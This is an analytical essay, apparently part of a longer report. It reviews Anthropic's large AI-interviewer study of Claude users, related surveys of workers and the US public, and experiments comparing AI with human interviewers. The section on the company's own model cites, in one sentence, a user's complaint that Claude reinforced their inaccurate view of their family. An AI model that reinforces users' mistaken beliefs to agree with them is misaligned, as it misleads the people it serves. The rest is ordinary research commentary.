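Anthropic acknowledged that its findings should be checked with structured surveys, and launched one the same day. Anthropic (2026) described the Economic Index Survey as a monthly series of interviews, again conducted by Anthropic Interviewer, about how AI is changing people's work and what they expect over the next year. Each month the company invites a new random sample of users whose personal accounts are at least two weeks old. Enthusiasts can't seek the survey out because invitations are random, but the people invited still decide whether to answer.

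The results published in June come from about 9,700 people whose answers Anthropic linked to a sample of up to 20 of their Claude sessions. Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions, so the results describe fairly regular users. Only 12% of the respondents were women. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs and 23% were managers, who make up 7% of US employment.

The survey suggests that people have a decent sense of how exposed their jobs are. Respondents estimated what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and their estimates were higher in occupations with higher observed exposure. The estimates also exceeded observed exposure, as we would expect if Claude's logs miss some of what AI can do. Nearly six in ten respondents chose a higher band for the following year than for the present. The expected increase was about the same in highly exposed jobs, such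 as software engineering, as in less exposed ones, such as construction management.

The difference between career stages also held up. Early-career workers said AI could do more of their work and were the most concerned about losing their jobs. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of tasks AI could do about 10 points lower than people in their first year. Respondents stated their own experience, so this result doesn't depend on Claude guessing who is senior.

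Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, for any reason. Of that group, 38% gave AI as a reason, or about 4% of all respondents. People were more worried about their colleagues, especially juniors. More than a third thought a junior colleague had over a 60% chance of losing their job. Both forecasts can be right only if respondents' own jobs are unusually secure, which may be partly true because many of them are managers or experienced specialists.

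One result seems to contradict the U-shape. Respondents who handed more whole tasks to Claude were more likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. Yet in the December interviews, people with the largest speedups were the most worried. There are a few ways to reconcile the two:

- Delegating a task isn't the same as doing one's job faster, and people who delegate a lot may be managers or founders with less to fear.
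- Enthusiasts may simply delegate more. Anthropic found much the same pattern after accounting for how long people had used Claude, but that is only a rough proxy for enthusiasm.
- Heavy delegators may just have stronger views. The published results are for the share who expected a positive effect, so the share expecting a negative one could have risen too if fewer people expected no effect.

Anthropic could easily check the third explanation, because it has both shares. For now, the best reading is that AI's heaviest users expect it to change their working lives a lot, and that whether they sound hopeful or afraid depends partly on what they are asked.

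Heavy delegators were also more likely to say that AI was making their skills more valuable, and they reported learning as much as everyone else. But Anthropic points out that people can lose a skill while feeling that they are learning, so these answers don't rule out cognitive atrophy.

### What Anthropic's staff and other Americans expect

If people who use AI more expect more from it, Anthropic's employees should have some of the highest expectations. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared them with US adults. According to a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees answered mostly the same questions in August 2026.

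| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (US figure: only those who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
| Think AI could handle 80% or more of their present job by 2030 (US figure: workers) | 5% | Over half |
| Average share of their working time that AI could cover by 2030 (US figure: people with jobs) | 28% | 75% |

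According to the Korean summary, the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was similar in both groups. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups disagree about AI's future abilities, not about how job markets respond to them. That is plausible, but pessimistic people in either group might give high answers to both questions, which would produce the same link even if they had no theory of the job market.

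The researchers also put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median US adult's answers implied economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. These growth rates are the model's results, not anyone's predictions. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference between them.

Employees see new models earlier than the public and use them more, so they may know something that other people don't. They also work for a company that will be worth much more if they are right, and people who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply there. We can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap comes from knowledge and how much from selection.

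Claude's users seem closer to the staff than to the public in what they expect of AI. In the June survey, over a third of users expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year, while 5% of US workers expected it to do 80% of theirs by 2030. The answer options differed, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The 81,000 interviews therefore can't show how most workers see the future of their jobs.

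The US public shares the interviewees' mix of optimism about output and worry about employment. An October 2026 survey of over 7,300 US adults found that people expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*).

### Whether the fears match actual job losses

US workers in Hartley and colleagues' survey estimated, on average, a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. The average was 25% for people who used AI at work and 18% for those who didn't. The survey covered 25,146 people in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026, but people who don't use AI at work were asked this question only in the last wave.

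A typical person is less worried than these averages suggest. Of those who didn't use AI at work, 53% put their chance of losing their job to it below 5%. If their answers averaged 2%, the others must have averaged about 36% to produce the overall 18%. Only 10% of the workers who used AI put the chance above 50%, about the same as the share of Claude users who thought they were likely to lose their job for any reason. The 20% average is also hard to reconcile with an earlier New York Fed survey, in which workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13%. That is about 24% over two years, so AI would have to account for most of that risk. Asking people about one specific danger probably makes it seem more likely to them.

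Hartley and colleagues then looked for actual job losses by comparing occupations with more and less theoretical exposure to AI before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Where predicted AI use was 10 points higher, job postings fell by a further 2.7%, and the share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose by a further 0.14 points. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the researchers could rule out a relative fall in postings of more than about 8%.

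When Hartley and colleagues used Anthropic's observed exposure instead, the relative fall in postings was 11% and clearly significant. They distrust this figure because firms that are already cutting costs may push their staff to use AI, in which case AI use would be a result of weak hiring, not its cause. That concern is reasonable, but observed exposure may also be better at finding the jobs where AI is replacing work, since it requires actual use and gives automation more weight. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, so "no effect on hiring" is too strong a conclusion. Neither measure showed a significant effect on layoffs.

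Massenkoff and McCrory also found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, and they estimated that their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point. They described a hypothetical "Great Recession for white-collar workers" in which unemployment in the most exposed quarter doubled from 3% to 6%. The headline of *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026) called this "absolutely possible", but Massenkoff and McCrory used it as an example of a change their method would have detected.

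The clearest signs of harm involve young workers, who also worried most in the interviews. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, with no such fall for older workers. The result was barely statistically significant, and some of these young people may have stayed in another job or gone back to school. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 16% relative fall in employment for the same age group in exposed occupations in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI automates work instead of assisting with it. Differences in education, or trends that began before ChatGPT, could account for part of such a fall.

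Hiring can slow while layoffs stay flat, because a company can shrink its junior staff by not replacing those who leave. People who never got a first job don't show up in layoff figures. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior roles made up a shrinking share of the technical positions Anthropic was hiring for. By August, the AI agents staff used were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. At a growing company, a smaller share of junior positions doesn't necessarily mean fewer of them, but it does mean that more of the growth is going to experienced people.

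Most interviewees were talking about the future, so the absence of layoffs so far doesn't show that they were wrong. Hartley and colleagues' job-postings data end in February 2025, ten months before the December interviews, and their layoff data end in November 2025.

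## The dispute over AI interviewers, March to November 2026

When Anthropic published the results of the 80,508 interviews, it said it believed this was "the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever conducted". The largest earlier studies it had found were the USC Shoah Foundation's Visual History Archive and the World Bank's "Voices of the Poor", with about 60,000 participants each. Several researchers who conduct interviews professionally objected, more to the word "qualitative" than to the numbers. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to parts of the dispute, but none used Anthropic's interviewer.

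### The two projects of about 60,000 people

The Shoah archive holds filmed testimonies, most of them from Holocaust survivors. The Next Web reports roughly 52,000 to 59,000 testimonies in 40 languages. A testimony typically lasts about two hours, and the interviewer sits with the witness, often in the witness's home. The archive's purpose is to preserve what each person remembers, so it would be valuable even if nobody counted how many witnesses said the same thing.

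At two hours each, the archive's 52,000 testimonies come to 104,000 hours. Anthropic's interviews took 10 to 15 minutes each, or 13,000 to 20,000 hours in total. Anthropic interviewed more people in more languages, but the archive holds at least five times as much conversation.

*Compacting*, a newsletter essay by Benn Stancil, retells the history of a World Bank project to hear from poor people how they experienced poverty. The idea emerged in the summer of 1998, and planning took about six months. Local researchers then spent another six months in communities in 23 countries, working 14 or 15 hours a day and often writing up their notes until dawn. They produced close to 10,000 pages of notes and national reports, and the final book came out in August 2000. Almost 400 people worked on the project, while Anthropic's interview project took about 25 people and three months.

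Stancil attributes all 60,000 participants to this fieldwork, but The Next Web says the whole project covered 60 countries, so some participants must have come from other research that the World Bank brought together. Many also spoke in discussion groups rather than individual interviews. If only individual interviews count, Anthropic's claim is therefore probably safer than its own comparison suggests. The Next Web also finds the claim plausible, but warns that the depth and stakes of the earlier projects "were of a different order".

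### Whether an interviewer needs a life of its own

Cotter and colleagues, the three Penn State researchers who doubted that Claude can adapt an interview as a person does, published the most detailed objection on 19 May on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. They distinguished qualitative data, which is anything that isn't a number, from qualitative inquiry, which explores the meaning people give to their experiences. They argued that Anthropic had collected the data without doing the inquiry. In Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation*, Cotter said more bluntly that the company seemed to "misunderstand (or misconstrue)" what qualitative research is.

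Their argument depends on two concepts. Positionality is the researcher's identity, experience and relationship to the people in the study. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may talk more freely about debt to an interviewer who also grew up poor. Reflexivity means examining how one's background and choices affect the research, and telling readers about it. When Cotter and her colleagues interview students, they consider how being professors may influence what the students tell them.

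Claude has no childhood or social class, so Cotter and colleagues conclude that it can't have a position or reflect on one. They add that this doesn't make it neutral, because a model can pick up stereotypes from its training data and assumptions from the company that made it.

If inquiry requires an interviewer with lived experience, no AI interview can qualify by definition, however good the transcript is. But Cotter and colleagues also predict that questions will become mechanical and that participants may respond differently, and researchers can test both predictions. They go too far when they describe the interviewer as merely executing a series of tasks. When the app developer made a comparison to conducting a symphony, Claude asked a follow-up question about it that nobody at Anthropic can have written in advance.

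The point about reflexivity is harder for Anthropic to dismiss, because people designed the study even though Claude conducted the interviews. Those people could have explained how working for an AI company influenced their decision to begin by asking for a wish, or to ask about a step AI had taken towards it. They could also have published the interviewer's instructions. Cotter and colleagues note that Anthropic didn't specify which prompts or hypotheses guided Claude's follow-up questions. Without this information, readers can't tell how much the interviewee directed the conversation.

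### Thin description

In *We need to build a qualitative renaissance*, Mark Thorpe of Truth Consulting blames his own industry for part of the problem. The article appeared in Research Live, a news site published by Britain's Market Research Society. Thorpe borrows the term "thick description" from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A thick description explains what people's words and actions mean within their culture and circumstances, while a thin one reports them and assumes everybody understands.

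Anthropic's account of the office worker in Colombia who cooked with their mother on a Tuesday is a thin description, in which AI saved time at work and the worker spent it with family. For a thick description, an anthropologist would want to know who usually cooks in that household, what the mother thinks about her child's job, and why this evening came to mind. Fifteen minutes of typing leaves little time to cover those questions.

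According to Thorpe, commercial researchers had already reduced qualitative work to talking to people and reporting what they said, and AI does that kind of research brilliantly. He doesn't want to ban AI interviews, but he thinks they and human-centred research should "live in different houses", with AI used to ask fairly simple, preset questions at scale. He also proposes that professional bodies accredit firms that do qualitative research and audit some of them every year.

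Thorpe sells the kind of research he wants to protect, but his division of labour is sensible. What people most want from AI is a fairly simple question, and thin answers from 80,508 people are useful. Using thin answers to explain a culture is a problem. Anthropic came closer to doing that when it read quotations from short interviews and connected East Asian users' wish for financial independence with duty to their parents.

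### What research does to the researchers

Stancil was enthusiastic at first. He had previously argued that businesses learn more from conversations with customers than from dashboards, and that AI would finally let them use thousands of such conversations. He planned to write that Anthropic had proved this, until he read the World Bank's report.

The World Bank's researchers described how the interviews had affected them. The team in Uzbekistan called the "insight and sympathy for our own people" its most important finding. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, a young man taking notes in a discussion group cried silently as he wrote. Stancil connects these accounts with a 2004 review of 515 studies, which found that contact between groups typically reduces prejudice. He asks whether anyone understands what people are really saying if one machine conducts the conversation and another condenses it into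 bullet points and quotations.

This objection concerns how organisations use interviews, and it would stand even if all of Anthropic's percentages were accurate. A manager who has talked in person with a laid-off worker may decide differently from one who has read that 22.3% of interviewees worry about jobs and the economy.

Anthropic's staff called reading the interviews "viscerally moving" and wrote that so much raw experience "knocks you sideways". Distance therefore doesn't rule out sympathy. But Claude helped pick the representative quotations, so the staff's impression of the interviewees came partly from Claude's choices. The World Bank's researchers could also be changed by people whose words wouldn't have made good quotations.

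### A company's model and the company's customers

One of the study's limitations, according to The Next Web, is that the interviewer was a product of the company running the study. Anthropic wrote the questions, supplied the interviewer, invited its own customers, classified their answers with the same family of models and selected what to publish. A tobacco company that studied smokers this way would face a lot of suspicion, even if every employee involved was honest.

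This arrangement could bias the results even if no one is dishonest. Customers may be polite about Claude when Claude is interviewing them. Claude may also recognise praise of AI more readily than an indirect complaint. When the same kind of model interviews people and codes their answers, the coding is unlikely to correct a misunderstanding from the interview.

Anthropic's editing also makes the quotations harder to interpret. People talked about AI in general, but Anthropic removed the names of other companies' products and left Claude's in. Readers can see that Claude helped someone get a diagnosis after nine years, but they can't tell which chatbot the Brazilian employee had to convince with photos.

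On the other hand, Anthropic published criticism that named Claude, including a complaint that it had reinforced a user's inaccurate view of their family. Some people also criticised Claude directly during the interview. The user in South Korea who lost a friend told the interviewer, "I should have talked with that friend, not you." The "you" suggests that this user saw the interviewer as the same Claude they had confided in. The developer who posted *anthropic research subject #80,508* likewise said that the interview felt "no different than chatting with Claude". Politeness evidently didn't stop everyone from criticising Claude, but a few critical quotations can't show how many others softened their answers.

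The published results also don't always make clear who is speaking. According to Anthropic, interviewees without concerns mostly regarded AI as neutral and likened it to electricity or the internet. But Anthropic didn't quote anyone who made that comparison, so readers can't tell whose examples these are.

It matters who chose electricity and the internet as examples, because they are flattering ones. Both spread almost everywhere, and few people would want to give them up. Someone could also call a gun or a television a neutral tool. If many interviewees independently thought of electricity, the comparison is evidence of how untroubled users see AI, but not if a researcher or Claude added it to make a summary clearer.

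Outsiders could settle such a question for the 1,250 professionals in the pilot by searching the public transcripts, but Anthropic hasn't released the full transcripts for the 80,508 Claude users. Li's work on identifying participants is a good reason not to release them. Anthropic could instead let a few outside researchers search and recode a sample under a confidentiality agreement, which would also address the broader worry about a company assessing its own work.

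### Scale, language and candour

Defenders of the method usually argue first from scale. Fadi Najadat, who commented on a reprint of the Penn State article, agreed that AI can't fully replace human interviewers, but asked what researchers should do when a study needs thousands of interviews in many countries and languages. Stancil quotes a proposal from development economists at MIT, who say they don't listen enough to poor people because they can't process thousands of hours of conversation. They want AI to process it.

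At 15 minutes each, Anthropic's 80,508 interviews would have taken one person about 20,000 hours, or some eleven working years. The World Bank's team of almost 400 could have done that much talking within a few weeks, but finding people who can interview in 70 languages, scheduling the conversations and paying for all of it would be much harder. For most questions, nobody will raise that money. The realistic alternative to AI interviews on this scale is a questionnaire, and Claude should be judged mainly against that.

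The range of languages is another advantage. People express feelings more precisely in the language they use at home, and a study only in English would have missed many of the interviewees. But the World Bank's local teams also spoke people's languages, and they knew the places too.

Anthropic argues in its defence that people may tell a machine more than they would tell a human interviewer. According to the appendix, which Stancil quotes, the company hadn't fully anticipated how candid people would be. They talked about grief, mental health crises, money troubles and failed relationships, which its human user researchers "rarely encounter in traditional interviews". Anthropic thinks this is partly because people face little social risk in being vulnerable when the listener isn't a person.

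That may be right, but the comparison is loose. Companies' user researchers usually ask about products, and people rarely mention a bereavement in answer to such questions. Claude's magic-wand question covered people's whole lives. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions may explain the candour. The number of interviews also matters. If only one person in a hundred confided something painful, that would still produce about 800 moving stories.

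Anthropic calls the result "a new form of social science" and adds that it is still learning how to do it. But the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld wrote in 1944 that researchers had always tried to combine the detail of qualitative work with techniques they could use on large numbers of people, and economists were using GPT-4 as an interviewer by 2023. Anthropic mostly added scale, along with access to users within the chatbot they already use.

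### A small model against trained interviewers

The most direct test so far of AI against human interviewers is small. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, recruited university students for interviews about asking for help with their studies. They randomly assigned the students to an AI system or to one of two human interviewers in the next room, and analyzed 20 interviews by the AI and 21 by the humans. Everyone typed in the same chat window, and the AI and human interviewers had the same guide and instructions. The students knew whether their interviewer was an AI or a human.

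| Average per interview, unless stated | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Length (median) | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Time to come up with the next question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters typed by the student in total | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| How specific the answers were, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| How relevant the answers were, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

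The AI collected 65% more text in about the same time because it asked more than twice as many questions. The human interviewers got longer individual answers, but that difference and the small difference in specificity could both be due to chance. With so few students, Guven and colleagues could only rule out a human advantage of more than about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, so they could have missed an advantage of half a point, which would be meaningful.

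Typing put the human interviewers at a disadvantage. They lost 39 seconds per question to reading and writing, and they couldn't use their voice or face to build trust. The guide also left out the friendly introduction that interviewers normally use. Guven and colleagues expect that human interviewers would do considerably better face to face. The study had only two human interviewers, so the results depend heavily on them.

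The AI was also at a disadvantage, because it was a model with only seven billion parameters, small enough for the researchers to run on their own machine and far weaker than the Claude models of 2025. On the first day it repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview, so Guven and colleagues discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system. Since even this model kept students on topic, Claude can probably do so too. The result is weaker evidence that Claude asks follow-up questions as good as a skilled person's.

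### Whether people answer a machine differently

The Irish Times' *Would you tell an AI interviewer what you really think?* (2026) suggested in November that people may answer survey questions differently when the interviewer is a chatbot. Guven and colleagues saw one clear sign of this in a study where students interviewed by either an AI or a human could press a button to skip a question. Five of the 20 students with the AI interviewer used the button, 22 times in all, and none of the 21 with a human interviewer did.

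The students may have found it less rude to refuse a machine than a person. This would fit Anthropic's explanation for candour, since an interviewer that can't be shocked can't be offended by a refusal either. If so, people will tell an AI interviewer more than they would tell a human when they want to talk, and less when they don't. Anthropic's published quotations come only from people who answered, so they would reflect the added candour but not the refusals.

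But there are other explanations. The AI often asked as many follow-ups as the guide allowed, and seven of its interviews reached the limit of 44 questions, so some students may have been fed up. The experiment can't separate the effect of knowing that the interviewer is a machine from the effect of its questions. To do that, researchers could give every participant the same AI interviewer and falsely tell half of them that a person is typing, though this would need careful ethical review. The experiment also doesn't test the claim about candour, because the students didn't discuss anything as painful as what Anthropic's interviewees disclosed.

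### What follow-up questions add to a survey

Several larger experiments compared an AI interviewer with ordinary survey questions. In the Ohio State experiment, conducted by Austin and colleagues, 2,243 US adults gave their views on immigration and tariffs, with or without an AI asking follow-ups. On average, people who talked to the AI wrote 70 more words about immigration and 57 more about tariffs than people who answered one standard "why" question, more than doubling the length of their answers. They also gave about 0.7 more reasons on each issue.

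The extra detail cost time. The median survey took under 7 minutes with only tick-box questions and 14.5 minutes when an AI conversation came first. But satisfaction was only 0.06 points lower on a seven-point scale with the AI, which could be chance. (One of the researchers works for CloudResearch, whose interviewing platform and participants the experiment used.)

The conversations also changed some people's answers, more often than a standard "why" question did. People who explained their choices to the AI were 13 percentage points more likely than those who only ticked boxes to answer the immigration question differently the second time, and 8 points more likely to do so on tariffs. Among people asked the standard "why" question, the increases were 6 and 3 points.

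The move towards the extremes was much smaller, averaging 0.064 points on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs, out of a possible 3. A plain "why" question had a similar effect on immigration (0.057), so most of the effect there may come from explaining one's view at all.

Another result from the same experiment matters more for Anthropic. People who talked to the AI before ticking any box ended up 0.35 points more supportive, on the seven-point scale, of letting undocumented immigrants stay. There was no such shift on tariffs. Claude scored people's attitudes to AI from the whole conversation, including what they said after it had asked about their hopes. If the conversation also made those attitudes 0.35 points more positive, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation between 1.2 and 1.5, the share of people rated positive would have been about 56% to 58% without the conversation,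 instead of 67%. If it made them more negative by the same amount, the share would have been about 76%. Nobody has measured whether talking to Claude about AI has any such effect, but Anthropic could easily test this by asking a random half of interviewees one tick-box question before the interview starts.

*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gain in detail. The researchers, from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, randomly assigned 1,800 people to chatbots that asked for elaboration and sorted answers into categories during the conversation. The answers were also more informative, but people rated the experience slightly lower.

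The chatbots sorted the answers moderately well but assigned slightly too many categories, because respondents tended to agree with what the chatbots put to them. The visual effects artist who said "yeah" to Claude's summary of their larger hope may have shown the same tendency.

OpenResearch's *Can AI help surveys keep up with how people work today* describes a pilot about stress in which about 79% of respondents chose to try the AI conversation. People who began with a one-word answer often went on to describe how money, caregiving, health and work were connected. But OpenResearch also concluded that fixed options are more efficient for some kinds of information and easier to compare.

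The greatest benefit may be seeing different reasons behind the same opinion. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), people in Germany talked to an AI about migration and then answered standard survey questions. Supporters of two parties, the SPD and the FDP, were fairly close on a scale of attitudes to immigration, but social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters talked about and 9% of what FDP supporters talked about. A survey would detect this difference only if it included a question about social cohesion. Anthropic's interviews have the same strength, because a list of hopes drawn up in advance might not have included relief for people who have trouble with planning and memory.

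### Liking the interview and wanting another

Anthropic's pilot found that nearly everyone was satisfied with the AI interview. Wuttke and colleagues also got good ratings, but their study shows why such ratings can mislead. They randomly assigned 1,039 people to speak with the AI, type, or choose between the two, but analyzed only 571. About a quarter were excluded because the researchers couldn't match their interviews with their surveys. Many others never finished, especially those who had to speak.

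The people who finished rated the AI interviewer as polite, clear and impartial, and felt that the conversation captured their views much better than the survey did. Yet many said they would prefer the standard survey next time, especially those who had typed, as Anthropic's interviewees did. The typed messages became shorter after about the tenth exchange, which Wuttke and colleagues take as a sign of fatigue. This makes it more likely that Anthropic's interviewees were also tiring by the time Claude asked about their worries.

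People who spoke used about twice as many words as people who typed (609 against 300 on average), so Anthropic's text-only format probably made its interviews less detailed. But most people given the choice typed, and a study that required everyone to speak would have lost more participants.

Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, asked people more directly to compare AI with a human interviewer. They analysed 66 voice interviews that a customised version of ChatGPT conducted with software professionals and students in Brazil. Of the participants, 91% rated the experience positively and 89% would do it again. But when asked whether they preferred an AI or a human interviewer, 38% leaned towards the human, 20% towards the AI, and 42% chose the middle. The most common complaints were generic questions and limited sensitivity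 to the answers, each from 29%.

The lead for human interviewers could be due to chance, since the sample was only 66 people. The figures also exclude anyone who gave up before submitting an interview. Even so, the two studies suggest that people can be content with an AI interview and still prefer something else.

The choice of model can also matter. When OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before their main study, Wuttke and colleagues tried it with the instructions they had written for the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 asked too many questions and let conversations lose focus, so they used GPT-4o. A newer model isn't automatically a better interviewer, and results from one system may not carry over to another.

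### Accurate coding and expert interviewers

Most of these experiments measured how much people said and how they felt about the conversation, so they provide less evidence on whether a model then counts the answers correctly. Austin and colleagues found a large difference between two ways of counting them. When they asked a model to summarise people's reasons for letting undocumented immigrants stay and to estimate how common each reason was, it rated family and humanitarian concerns as "high" and the lack of a criminal record as "medium". The true shares were 13.5% and 48.6% respectively.

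The model did much better when it labelled comments one at a time. Of the 300 labels the researchers checked, four were clearly wrong and another 16 were doubtful. Anthropic also had Claude classify each interview separately, so its percentages come from the more reliable method. But checking the labels a model assigned doesn't reveal the ones it missed, and political arguments are probably easier to label than someone's deepest wish.

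AI does less well in comparisons with skilled interviewers. Wuttke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cuevas and others in which expert interviewers got richer material than language models did. The economist Xavier Jaravel, who helped develop a free platform for AI interviews at the London School of Economics, thinks the method gets far more detail than a static online survey. But his paper, quoted in Fast Company Middle East, states that AI-led interviews "never match the best human experts", and he agrees that long ethnographic interviews are far better.

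Anthropic hasn't compared its AI interviewer with experienced human interviewers. It could offer a few hundred randomly chosen users an interview with one on the same questions, then have people code both sets of transcripts without knowing who asked the questions. If the human interviewers' subjects named different wishes, or raised worries that Claude's interviewees seldom mentioned, Anthropic would know which of its rankings depend on the interviewer.

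## How the users' answers compare with a poll of 52,000 Americans

The Anthropic Public Record, Anthropic's poll of the American public, includes people who don't use AI, whom the interviews couldn't reach. YouGov finished the poll on 11 December 2025, as the week of interviews was ending, so both groups had the same news and the same AI models in mind. Anthropic published the results on 12 June 2026. The most common fear was that AI would take jobs (64%), and the most common hope was that it would cure diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's (48%).

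YouGov drew separate samples of people aged 16 and over in every state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, aiming for about 1,000 in most of them. Small states are therefore overrepresented, so the weighting counts a Vermonter's answer for much less than a Californian's. This weighting raises the national margin of error to 0.6 points, compared with about 0.4 for a simple random sample of 51,993.

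A more important limitation is that YouGov's panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys online. Anthropic weighted the responses by state, age, gender, education and race, but not by how comfortable people are with technology. The poll may therefore include too few people who avoid AI, though it must include far more of them than the interviews did.

### Hopes for the world and wishes for oneself

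Helping people with disabilities came second among the public's hopes (36%). Technological progress and making life easier in general tied for third, at 23%. Each person chose three hopes from a list of 17, so the average for each hope was at most about 18%. Therapy and reducing loneliness were among the least popular.

Claude's users seem to want almost the opposite of what the poll's respondents want. Only 9.4% had a main wish about society, the category that would usually include a cure for cancer, while 13.7% wanted AI to help them grow or heal. But Claude's magic-wand question invited personal wishes, and someone who ticks "curing disease" on a list may still answer that question with a wish about their inbox.

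People may also accept a use of AI that ranks low in the poll. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 46% of US adults said AI should play at least a small role in providing mental health support. But few of them would pick therapy as one of their top three hopes from a list that included curing Alzheimer's.

The two groups probably do differ on work. For each of 14 workplace tasks, poll respondents said how well AI could do it and how much AI involvement they wanted in their own job. On most tasks, a majority wanted none. Nearly half wanted none even for research, which 75% thought AI could do at least as well as a person. Among Claude's users, the most common wish was for AI to take over routine work. The question format can't easily explain this difference, because poll respondents could easily say that they wanted AI's help.

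### Why the percentages can't be subtracted

The public's three most common fears all came up in the interviews too, but at much lower rates.

| Fear | US public, choosing from a list | Claude users, unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss (users: jobs and the economy) | 64%, first of 20 | 22.3%, second of 13 |
| Losing the ability to think for oneself | 56%, second | 16.3%, fourth |
| Misinformation | 52%, third | 13.6%, sixth |

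The 42-point gap probably overstates how much more the public worries about jobs than Claude's users do, because the poll's list reminded people of worries they might not have raised themselves. Anthropic also counted poll respondents who were only "somewhat worried".

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* (2021) describes a test of how much the question format affects answers. After the 2008 presidential election, pollsters asked Americans which issue had mattered most to their vote. When given five options, 58% chose the economy. When people had to answer in their own words, 35% named it, and 43% gave an answer that wasn't among the five options.

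Pew Research Center's 2025 survey shows a similar effect for one of the fears in the table. Asked directly, 51% of adults were extremely or very concerned that using AI would make people worse at doing things on their own, and another 31% were somewhat concerned. The combined 82% is well above the 56% in Anthropic's poll, where people first had to pick the worry from a list of 20. In the same survey, Pew asked people who rated AI's risks as high to explain why in their own words. The most common reason, given by 27% of them, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Since 57% of adults rated the risks as high, that is about 15% of all adults.

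The share of Americans with this fear is 15%, 56% or 82%, depending on how the pollster asks. Among Claude's users, 16.3% raised it, which is close to the lowest of these figures, and in both cases people had to bring it up themselves. The match is partly luck, because Pew's category includes damage to relationships and Pew asked only people who saw high risks. But this comparison gives no sign that Claude's users worry about this less than the public does, whereas comparing 16.3% with 56% would suggest that they worry much less.

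Changing a question's format tends to affect rankings less than percentages. In the 2008 test, when people answered in their own words, the economy still ranked far ahead of the other four listed issues, which together drew at most 22% of answers. It is therefore reasonable to say that worries about jobs and about people losing their own abilities rank high among both Claude's users and the American public.

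Both groups also ranked AI escaping human control fairly low among their worries. Existential risk came last among the users' thirteen main concerns, and the public worried more about people misusing AI, such as for crime, surveillance or terrorism, than about AI "going rogue". But when Americans were shown a list of possible harms, each one worried at least a quarter of them.

Unreliability, the users' most common worry, isn't among the public's top five. This may be because non-users seldom run into AI's mistakes, or because the poll didn't list it as an option.

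### How much of the gap comes from who uses Claude

People who use AI at work every day were less likely to worry about job loss than people who never use it at work (54% against 70%). The gap was similar for worry about dependency (46% against 62%).

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much self-selection affected the interviews. Jobs and the economy came up in 24.6% of North American interviews, 39 points below the public's 64%. Daily users are probably more like Claude's users than the general public is, and comparing the interviews with their answers instead reduces the gap to 29 points. About three quarters of the gap remains, and most of that presumably comes from the difference in format.

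In the poll, 64% of the public ticked jobs, compared with 54% of daily AI users. If unprompted mentions differ in the same proportion, about 29% of ordinary North Americans would have mentioned jobs in an interview, rather than 24.6%. This estimate corrects only for how much people use AI. Claude users who agree to an interview about their vision of AI may also be more enthusiastic about it than other daily users.

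About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives, and they worried less than the public about every harm on the list. Nearly two thirds of them described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. Anthropic thinks their lower worry probably reflects that outlook. They may well have had it before they tried a chatbot, so the figures don't show that using AI makes people less worried.

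### Worry among people who rely on AI

Anthropic also asked how disrupted people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't. Anthropic concludes that people who fear dependency mostly don't depend on AI yet.

The question is an imperfect test of that, because the fear is about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and a student who has stopped doing so may not mind losing a chatbot for a day. Teachers can also worry about their students without relying on AI themselves. In the poll, only people in arts and design worried more about dependency than educators did.

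In the poll, people who relied on AI worried less. Anthropic's rounded fractions imply that about 43% of those who would feel significant disruption without AI worried about dependency, compared with about 60% of everyone else. This also seems to contradict the interviews, in which people who mentioned learning from AI were more likely than average to mention cognitive atrophy.

But "everyone else" includes the people who don't use AI, who would hardly notice its absence and who worry the most. The interviews included only users. Among users, those who rely on AI more could still worry more, and Anthropic could check this by repeating the comparison without the non-users.

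### Why exposed workers worry more and daily users worry less

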